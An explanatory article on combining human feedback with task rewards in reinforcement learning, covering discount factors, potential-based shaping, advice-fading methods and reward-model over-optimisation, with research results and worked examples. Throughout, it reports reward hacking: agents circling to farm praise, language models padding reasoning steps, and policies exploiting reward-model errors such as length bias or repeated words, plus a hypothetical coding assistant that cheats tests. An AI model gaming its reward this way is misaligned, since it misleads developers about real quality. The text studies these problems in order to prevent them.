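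The trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0 all of them gave mostly positive reward, whereas at 0.99 and above most gave mostly negative reward. One person training an agent with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still left a positive circuit in place. Constant punishment would remove every positive circuit, but it would also teach the agent to end the episode as fast as possible, whether by success or failure.

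Short-sighted learning avoids the problem because the agent takes the action it predicts will please the trainer most at that moment. Praise for each correct step is then enough. Most earlier projects had used discount factors of 0.9 or below for human reward, although values below 0.9 are rare for programmed rewards. Knox and Stone's results give a reason for using lower discount factors with human reward.

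### Tasks that continue after success

In an episodic task, the agent stops receiving praise once it reaches the goal. Knox and Stone removed this penalty for finishing by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and having it count the rewards that followed. In a continuing task like this, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so a trainer whose feedback is generally positive no longer gives the agent a reason to avoid the goal.

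Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with 107 trainers. Success was now similar at every discount factor below 1, and the share of agents that reached the goal all five times was highest at 0.99. They describe this result as the first known success in training a far-sighted agent on live human reward.

Even in a continuing task, an agent does better to circle if the loop earns more reward per step than repeated trips to the goal. If a teacher gives equal praise for every step on the path, walking back and forth earns as much as going to the house.

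The successful agents could also update the value of every cell about 40 times per move, an advantage that is unrealistic in larger tasks. When Knox and Stone tested an algorithm that concentrated on nearby cells, the median agent took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the original algorithm. They suspect that praise made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, which still had a value of zero, so the agent stayed where it had already been and did not learn what lay near the goal.

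In a further experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. When the task was episodic, agents with the weaker algorithm reached the goal ten times more often than those with the stronger one. Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker algorithm was less able to find the positive circuits. If that is right, a better optimiser can make a badly designed reward more harmful.

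### What short-sightedness costs

An agent with γ = 0 learns which action people like in each situation, but not what the actions are for. The trainer has to guide every step, and the agent is unlikely to find a better method than the trainer knows. Despite these drawbacks, training an agent this way on human approval may still be worthwhile as a defence against the agent manipulating the people who give feedback.

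Knox and Stone tested how well agents that had learned to reach the goal in the continuing maze coped with changes. They first started each agent from each of ten cells off the usual route. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from every cell, and agents with lower discount factors generally did worse. Some of the difference may reflect how much of the maze each agent had seen in training. They then blocked the usual route. Nine of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

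With a combined reward, short-sightedness also weakens the task reward. A reward of 10 that arrives 20 steps later has a present value of 8.2 at γ = 0.99, 1.2 at γ = 0.9 and 0 at γ = 0. If the task reward comes only at the end, then at γ = 0 it affects just the last step, and approval determines what the agent does at all the others. Setting γ = 0 therefore protects the agent from loops but leaves it dependent on the trainer's judgement of each step.

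### Summing the scores of reasoning steps

A similar problem can arise when developers score each step of a language model's reasoning and add up the scores. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce more "thinking" steps, which its reward model scored highly, instead of steps that solved the problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) also reports unnecessary steps and nonsensical text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which such behaviour did not make answers more accurate. These scores typically estimate whether a step is correct or useful, not whether people like it, but they create the same incentive because every extra step with a positive score increases the total.

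The opposite can happen when extra steps reduce the reward. In another run described in *Stop Summation*, the method of subtracting an average score penalised responses with more steps. The model eventually put its whole response into one enormous step.

To fix this, the paper uses the lowest step score instead of the sum, so adding another high-scoring step can't raise the result. The 2024 paper instead limits both the step rewards and their total, which reduced the problem in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

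The same choice arises for a coding assistant that receives a rating after each segment of its work. With λ = 0.2, each four-star rating adds 0.15 to the combined reward. If the ratings are summed without discounting, splitting one job into seven four-star segments earns 1.05, slightly more than the reward of 1 for passing the tests. If only the lowest rating counts, the split earns no more than a single four-star segment.

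## Using human advice without changing the best policy

Counting only the lowest rating limits how much reward an agent can earn from approval, but the agent can still earn some. Another approach treats human feedback as advice about how to do the task and lets the task reward alone define success. Feedback may then speed up learning, but the policy that earns the most task reward should remain the best one, whatever people praise. Some designs add a reward whose total cancels out, while others leave the reward unchanged and use advice only to influence which actions the agent tries.

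### An added reward that cancels out

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over the first three steps of any route, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

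The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. If the task does end, the designer makes that term zero by setting the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, without changing their ranking.

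The four bicycle positions in the row from Klassen's example can be given potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0. Without discounting, moving from the second position to the third adds 3 and moving back subtracts 3, so the loop adds nothing and uses up two steps.

With γ = 0.9, the move forward adds 0.9 × (−3) + 6 = 3.3, and the move back adds 0.9 × (−6) + 3 = −2.4. After discounting the second move, the loop earns 1.14. Riding straight to the goal from the second position earns 6 in shaping rewards, but the loop delays this by two steps, which reduces its value to 4.86. The 1.14 exactly offsets that loss, so the total is 6 with or without the loop. It is also 6 if the bicycle loops forever.

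The same arithmetic applies to a coding assistant whose star ratings serve as potentials. A first segment rated four stars would add 0.75, further four-star segments would add nothing, and the end of the job would subtract the 0.75, so the assistant would gain nothing by splitting up its work. Changing the feedback weight λ would not change the agent's priorities either, because λΦ is also a potential. Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows this exception, in which two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

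### What the guarantee leaves open

A reward that adds up to a constant can still help, because it arrives earlier than the task reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains this effect using Q-values, an agent's estimates of how much future reward each action in each state will bring. Suppose one agent receives shaping rewards, while another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values. If both store their estimates in a table and have the same experiences, they make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on differences between Q-values. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that the agent gradually corrects through experience.

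Wiewiora warns that an agent whose initial Q-values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. In theory, adding a constant to every potential does not change the ranking of policies. But in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that such a shift improved learning in agents that use neural networks. How much shaping helps depends on the initial Q-values and on the task's own rewards.

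*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping methods that change during training, describes two ways designers can also break the cancellation by accident. The first is to multiply the shaping reward by a weight that falls during an episode. If the weight drops by half, the agent in effect keeps half the potential it holds at that moment, so it gains by being in a highly rated state when the drop happens. To avoid this, the weight must multiply the potential itself, which gives γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w and w′ are the weights on leaving s and on reaching s′. The second arises when an agent learns from stored experience. If the software recomputes the potential of the state reached but keeps an old value for the state left, the potentials no longer cancel.

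### Why praise is rarely a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that if designers add a reward for transitions between states while knowing nothing about the environment's dynamics or the task's reward function, only a potential-based reward is certain to preserve the best policies, apart from a positive rescaling of the whole reward. For any other form, there is some task in which the addition makes a worse policy optimal.

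The converse doesn't rule out that another bonus is harmless in a particular task, and a designer who knows the environment well may be able to show that it is. But people usually add human feedback because they lack that kind of knowledge.

Ordinary praise seldom has the required form. Without discounting, potential-based rewards must sum to zero around any closed loop, but most of Ho and colleagues' dog trainers gave feedback with a positive total. People also tend to judge actions ("turn right here") instead of rating how promising each state is. Potentials can cover actions too, in the form F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), but *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows how this can cancel the advice. Suppose an expert encourages the same action in two states by giving it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from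 one state to the other and the agent then repeats it, the extra reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement for following the advice.

Live feedback also shifts as the agent improves, which a fixed potential can't represent. Bahrpeyma cites research in which trainers rewarded progress relative to the learner's current ability, so the same action earned different feedback at different stages.

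### Turning any advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed to let the agent work out the potential for itself. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), accepts any advice reward, such as +1 for each praised action. Alongside its usual Q-values, the agent learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), from the negative of the advice. Once these values settle, they satisfy on average

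Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The agent then receives a reward in the form of a potential difference, which on average equals what the expert wanted to give. The paper claimed that the best policy stays the same if all the Φ values start at zero.

The researchers tested DPBA on a 20-by-20 grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners and a task reward only at the goal. The advice rewarded every move right or down, the directions that lead towards the goal. When they added this advice directly to the task reward, the agent found a positive cycle and got worse as training went on. With DPBA, it learned much faster than an agent without advice.

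They also used cart-pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. Here the advice rewarded pushes in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps, out of a maximum of 10,000, for which each agent balanced the pole in the last tenth of training.

| Use of advice | Best discount factor for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
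|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| DPBA | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Adding the advice directly did little harm here because the task is to keep going as long as possible, so an agent that keeps collecting rewards is also doing the task. The results favour DPBA, but all the advice was good, so the experiments could not show whether bad advice would change the final policy.

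### The flaw in the proof

If the agent receives the original advice on average, that advice should be able to mislead it just as it would if the designers had added it directly. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) showed that the advice can indeed mislead the agent.

The original proof added up the shaping rewards from the beginning of training and concluded that they shift each Q-value by −Φ₀(s, a), the initial potential, which would leave nothing to correct when Φ₀ = 0. But an agent that visits a state at time t adds up rewards from time t onwards, so the shift is −Φ_t(s, a), the potential at that moment. In DPBA this shift can change the agent's choice because it differs between actions, whereas potentials that depend on the state alone shift the value of every action equally.

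Suppose a coding agent can finish a job with a full fix, worth a task reward of 1, or a partial patch, worth 0.5. A misguided reviewer gives +1 for the patch. The patch's Φ settles at −1, so its shaping reward is 0 − (−1) = 1. The agent learns a value of 1.5 for the patch and 1 for the fix, so it chooses the patch. To choose correctly, it must add the current Φ back to the learned values before comparing them, which gives 0.5 for the patch and 1 for the fix.

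Behboudian and colleagues tested both versions on a grid of only four cells, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The corrected version settled on the best route, but the original DPBA never did, even when the agent explored more.

However, the correction removed the benefit of good advice. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without any advice, because its Q-values lagged behind changes in Φ. Suppose the reviewer in the coding example now praises the full fix. The agent may have learned the fix's value when its Φ was −0.4, which gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. By the time Φ reaches −1, the corrected value is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for the patch. The agent therefore avoids the fix until its Q-values catch up.

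### Fading the advice

Behboudian and colleagues then dropped the idea of changing the reward. In their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone. It still learns Φ from the negative of the advice, but uses it only to choose actions, picking the one with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since −Φ is the long-run value of following the advice, this formula favours advised actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/K after each episode, so the advice has no influence after K episodes. From then on the agent acts on the task reward alone and can still find the best policy if it has enough time and exploration left.

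In the four-cell grid, PIES reached the best policy with both advisers and learned slightly faster with the good one. In the 20-by-20 grid and a 200-step version of cart-pole, it learned faster than an agent without advice. The two larger tests used only good advice, so the evidence that PIES recovers from bad advice comes from the four-cell grid. The guarantee also covers only the end of training, so the agent can still favor a loop that collects a lot of advice while ξ is high.

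The researchers also chose the length of the fade to suit the advice. In the four-cell grid, K was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance.

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) describes an agent that makes this choice during training. At the start of each episode, the agent decides whether to follow the advice or its own task-based policy, and it compares the resulting task rewards. Its own policy performs badly at first, which makes mediocre advice look better than it is. In one grid, the goal was worth 100, but the advice led to a nearer exit worth 5. With a simple rule that mostly picked whichever option had earned more reward so far, the agent kept following the advice. With either of two methods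 that also estimated how much its own policy might still improve, it learned to reach the goal.

A third method, lazy PIES, chooses between the two options with equal probability until the advice has the lower average return, then permanently stops using the advice. All three methods sped up learning when the advice was good, and recovered when it pointed directly away from the goal. As in the DPBA and PIES experiments, the advice came from fixed rules or trained programs instead of people, so it was probably more consistent than live human feedback would be.

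### Influencing actions instead of rewards

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, had already compared similar designs using feedback from human trainers. They noticed that TAMER agents, which learn only from human signals, improve quickly but level off below what an agent can eventually reach with the task reward. They designed TAMER+RL to combine TAMER's fast early learning with the higher final performance of learning from the task reward. All its methods use Ĥ, the predicted human signal, with a weight β.

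| Method | Rule | Where feedback enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′ = R + βĤ | The reward the agent learns from |
| Q augmentation | Q′ = Q + βĤ | Both learning updates and action choice |
| Action biasing | Q′ = Q + βĤ, only when choosing | Action choice |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ | Action choice |

Reward shaping in this table is the ordinary combined reward, with no potential. In every method except Q augmentation, β shrank after each episode.

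The researchers tested the methods on cart-pole and on mountain car, in which an agent has to drive a car up a hill as quickly as possible. They used models of two trainers for mountain car and of one trainer, who was one of the researchers, for cart-pole. To count as a full success, a method had to beat both the TAMER agent and an agent trained on the task reward alone, in total reward over the run and in performance at the end.

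Action biasing and control sharing met all these criteria on both tasks. Q augmentation met them only on cart-pole, where it still performed significantly worse than the first two methods. Reward shaping helped on mountain car, but on cart-pole even its best weight made no significant difference. Action biasing and control sharing were also the least sensitive to the choice of β, which matters because a designer may not be able to try many values.

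Knox and Stone explain these results by arguing that advice is useful mainly for deciding what to try. Reward shaping affects exploration only indirectly, by distorting the values the agent learns. Action biasing steers exploration directly and lets the agent learn accurate values from experience. The middling result for Q augmentation fits this explanation, since it both steers exploration directly and affects the learned values. Q augmentation is also nearly equivalent to shaping with Ĥ as a potential over states and actions, which has a formal guarantee, yet agents using it learned less well than agents using action biasing, a simpler method.

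In these tests, people finished training the agent before it began to learn from the task reward. For trainers who want to step in at any time, Knox and Stone made β depend on how recently the agent had received training in similar situations. In one illustration, β is 90% of its maximum near recently trained states and 5% far from them. β rises while the person is training the agent and fades afterwards.

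With this version, action biasing and control sharing both outperformed learning from the task reward alone. Even in the closest comparison, the agent with human help earned almost twice as much reward. Each condition had only three training runs, too few for statistical significance, and an author was again the trainer. Also, β fades out only if the trainer stops giving feedback. If a product's users kept sending ratings, they would keep renewing β, and the task reward would never take over completely.

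### When approval is part of the goal

All these designs assume that the task reward is correct and that feedback is a hint about how to earn it. Knox and Stone say that the human model "provides guidance but not an objective". Their test tasks fit this assumption. In mountain car, for example, the only goal is to reach the top quickly. Users of a coding assistant want code that passes its tests, but they also want readable code and honest reports, which the tests may not measure.

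The three responses used earlier to illustrate the feedback weight show what fading does in such a case. A does the task best, B gives up some task reward for more approval, and C fails the task but gets by far the most approval. Suppose an agent using PIES has learned the task reward and approval of each. The weight ξ then acts as λ did, so the agent chooses C until ξ falls to about 0.21, then switches to A. If C were not available, it would choose B until ξ fell to 0.5, then switch to A. Fading the advice eventually rules out C, but it also rules out B, even if the designers value approval enough to prefer B.

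The guarantee that human advice won't change the best policy also preserves mistakes in the task reward. If an assistant can pass the tests by cheating, reviewers may steer it away from cheating for a while. Once their influence fades, cheating earns the full reward again, and the guarantee prevents their objections from permanently changing which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping is even less suited to a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt. The prompt is the state before the response, and the final potential is zero. Every response to a given prompt therefore receives the same extra reward, −Φ(prompt), so a potential over states cannot favour one response over another.

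Designers often use human feedback because they can't specify some of their goals in the task reward. But praise can be ambiguous. "Good" might mean that the agent is getting closer to a solution, in which case it could safely forget the praise later, or that the user values this kind of work for its own sake. DeepSeek's researchers introduced preference rewards near the end of training instead of fading them out, which makes sense if approval is part of the goal. However, an agent that is still rewarded for approval at the end of training still has an incentive to exploit that reward.

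## Over-optimising a model of human judgement

When the human-feedback term H is a reward model's prediction of human approval, an agent can raise H by finding responses that the model overrates, including some that no person would praise.

### How training selects a reward model's errors

To build a reward model, engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of human feedback that the rest of the network turns a prompt and a response into a list of features, and the score can be a weighted sum of them. The seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 such features. With limited data, many weightings predict annotators' choices about equally well.

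Annotators typically compare responses sampled from the reference policy, so the reward model is most reliable on similar responses. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable. After enough updates, the policy produces responses unlike any that the annotators saw, a change known as distribution shift. The reward model's scores for these responses are extrapolations. Penalties for moving away from the reference policy slow this shift.

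The reward model's extrapolated scores are too low for some responses and too high for others. Training makes the policy produce fewer of the underrated responses and more of the overrated ones, so a reward model that is right on average can still reinforce the wrong behaviour.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example that uses best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The researchers used a small reward model to select the response and a much larger one to stand in for human judgement. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected response was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small model and 0.48 on the large one. With n = 100, the selected response was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on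 the small model and −0.34 on the large one.

With n = 30,000, an answer about potholes replaced the tornado answer as the winner. It scored 0.95 on the small model and 0.55 on the large one, where it beat the sponge answer. Results for single questions are erratic, so the rise and fall of true reward becomes clear only in averages over many questions.

### Chance errors, shortcuts and copied bias

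A reward model can overrate a response for several reasons, and they call for different remedies. The simplest is chance. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Gao and colleagues show that

expected true reward = score × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where V_true and V_noise are the variances of the true reward and the noise. If the variances are equal, a response with a score of 2 has an expected true reward of 1. The policy gets less than the score promised, but a higher score still means a higher expected true reward. Under these assumptions, chance errors waste some of the effort of training without ever making the true reward fall. More comparisons reduce them.

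A learned shortcut is a feature that correlated with quality in the annotators' data and that the reward model scores instead of quality. Common shortcuts include length, formatting and a confident tone. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may come to score length itself, and a policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help much, because the shortcut predicts those comparisons well. The reward model needs comparisons in which the worse answer has more of the feature.

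The third possibility is that the reward model is accurate and the people are biased. If annotators prefer longer answers because they look more thorough, or users reward a warm farewell regardless of what came before it, a perfect reward model will score those answers higher too. Training it on more of the same data will make it reproduce the bias more accurately.

These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of test pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer one would have agreed with them that often. The reward model agreed with them 70.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 86.8% when annotators had preferred the longer response and 39.3%, worse than chance, when they had preferred the shorter one.

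The 66% could reflect a human bias towards length, or the longer answers may have been more helpful. The 39.3% is easier to interpret because the annotators chose the shorter response in those pairs, so the reward model was relying on length, or something correlated with it, more heavily than they were.

### The scaling laws of 2022

Human labels were too expensive for Gao and colleagues to measure over-optimisation with people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. As a policy optimised a proxy, they could score the policy's responses with the gold model as often as they liked.

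They measured how far the policy had moved as d = √KL, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. The average gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed these formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the errors pull it down. The researchers found the formulas by trying several on their data rather than deriving them. But they fixed the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they later tested it up to n = 60,000.

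For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

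The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d throughout, so it does not show where the true score peaks. The peak is broad, and stopping anywhere between KL values of 9 and 36 would leave the true score at most 0.11 below its maximum. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 41 and raises the true reward there from 1.79 to 2.24. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to distribution shift, since simple random errors could not have made the true reward fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

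The researchers treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so their results don't account for its errors or for human bias. They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for policies that can.

Some methods train the policy directly on annotators' comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Over-optimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much.

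### How much data helps, and how soon policies exploit the gaps

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

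σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the designers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the others. Even if it could always pick the best of N draws from a normal distribution, its average result would be at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. With p = 1, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The same formula suggests stopping once K passes roughly log(pM), because further movement can't add true reward and risks over-optimisation.

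Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, and a method that reweights sampled responses. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two can't be distinguished for that proxy, although the square root fit better for the larger ones. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, peak reward still grew at a similarly slow rate.

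They did not train a policy, and their theory leaves out shortcuts. If the rewards of different responses are independent, no shared feature such as length can raise the scores of a whole class of responses at once. The formula is best treated as an upper limit on what the data can support, and real reward models will probably fall short of it.

Two studies that did train policies show how early the decline can come. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward model for two passes through the data. They compared its answers with the starting model's at regular checkpoints. In two of their three baseline runs, one of which had a length penalty, the win rate began to fall after step 52. The win rate held steady in the third run, whose settings the researchers had tuned to control length.

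In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a newer 35-billion-parameter Qwen model separately as a counsellor and as a story writer, for 200 steps of 512 responses each. The counselling reward model was based on clinical psychologists' judgements, and the writing one on human preferences between stories. Both reward-model scores kept rising, but the counsellor's score on MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end of training. The writer's score on a creative writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 out of 100 to 54.8.

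The trained models had become repetitive. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit does much harm in one response. The reward model scored each response separately, so scores did not fall as a habit spread.

Baldo and colleagues then ran the counselling model through several turns of conversation with a simulated patient, so that the reward model's input would include earlier replies. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. The repetition also spread to text that the reward model never scored. By the end of training, 59% of the counselling model's private reasoning traces contained the name of the internet forum that the prompts came from, up from 1%.

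### Separating length from quality

If designers know which shortcut a reward model uses, they can try to train it out. Chen and colleagues gave their reward model two outputs, Q for quality and L for length, which share the same features. During fitting, the sum Q + L has to predict the annotators' choices. An additional loss pushes length into one output and out of the other:

|ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length)

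Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The loss is lowest when Q has no correlation with length and L has a perfect correlation with it. Another loss keeps the two sets of feature weights orthogonal. The researchers then train the policy using only Q as the reward.

The correlation between score and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy at predicting annotators' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The researchers then trained seven-billion-parameter chat models with both kinds of reward model. Eight college students compared the ODIN-trained models with models trained using an ordinary length penalty, at matched average lengths. They preferred the ODIN-trained models at each length, most clearly at the longest. The study was small, with 60 prompts per comparison, but GPT-4 also rated the ODIN-trained models higher.

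However, the reward model still tended to score longer responses higher. When annotators had preferred the shorter response, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still below chance. This may be because the loss removes the correlation across responses to many prompts, but doesn't stop Q from scoring the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher. Q may also have learned to reward other features that go with length, such as lists or added detail.

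Correcting for length may not prevent over-optimisation either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have worsened it. ODIN also requires designers to name and measure the shortcut in advance, and few would have anticipated one less obvious than length, such as "galactic".

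### Combining several reward models

An ensemble needs no such list. Designers train several reward models that differ in their random starting points or their data, and combine their scores. They can take the mean, or they can be pessimistic and take the lowest. Suppose three models score three bug-fix reports:

| Report | Scores | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
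| Odd phrase that one model overrates | 3.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Padded with confident filler | 1.8, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

When the three models' scores are averaged, the odd phrase beats the accurate report. Using the lowest score instead removes that advantage, because the other two models don't share the error. But all three overrate the padding, so it wins under either rule. An ensemble can therefore catch chance errors in individual models but not shortcuts they all share, and reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many of them. If the annotators prefer padding, models that predict their judgements more accurately will only agree more closely in favouring it.

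The evidence on ensembles is mixed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, call ensembles with conservative scoring promising, but note that an earlier study found limited improvements from ensembles. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a pessimistic reward model can succeed where an ordinary one fails, provided the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour. That condition is hard to meet once the policy has moved far from the responses annotators saw.

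Pessimism has drawbacks as well. The designers must run every model on every response, unless they average the models' weights into a single network. A good response can also get a low minimum score because it is new, in which case the policy never learns it.

### Collecting new labels on current behaviour

A more direct answer to distribution shift is to keep collecting human feedback on the policy's current behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) did this for video games, updating the reward model as the agent learned. To see what the updates contributed, the researchers also froze the final reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. Those agents exploited errors in the frozen models.

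The formula of Gao and colleagues suggests how large the benefit could be. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the earlier example, a single run to d = 8 goes well past the peak and ends at 1.35. Four rounds of distance 2 gain 1.45 each, or 5.8 in total. The researchers didn't expect this to hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and they left the assumptions for others to test.

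Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of labelling and training, using a reward model of seven billion parameters in place of human labellers. In each round, this model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a small reward model and optimised a policy of 410 million parameters against it. True reward improved over the rounds, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method they tried.

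Pooling the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, which included using only the newest labels or sampling from every round to keep the total constant. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most dependable choice, though it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, because training with a new reward model doesn't automatically undo behaviour learned from an old one.

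Baldo and colleagues tried a targeted version, pairing good counselling replies from their policy with replies from the same policy that showed a known exploit. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. A new policy trained on it again improved and then declined on MindEval, mostly through different exploits. The two reward models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test data (78.48% and 78.61%), so that accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimisation.

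The researchers ran only one round, and they selected the preferred replies using the original reward model's scores and a language model that checked for the known exploits, instead of asking people to choose. New human judgements might have corrected more, although the results from repeated rounds suggest they would not have corrected everything.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' own remedy, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and looks for exploits while the policy is still learning. The reward for a response becomes

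reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that apply)

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that score above average for their prompt, because training will reinforce those. It can add one penalty at a time for a flaw that a judge can check in a single response, such as asking two or more separate questions in one turn. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the list of penalties. A penalty drops off the list when no sampled response triggers it any more.

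| | Peak | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

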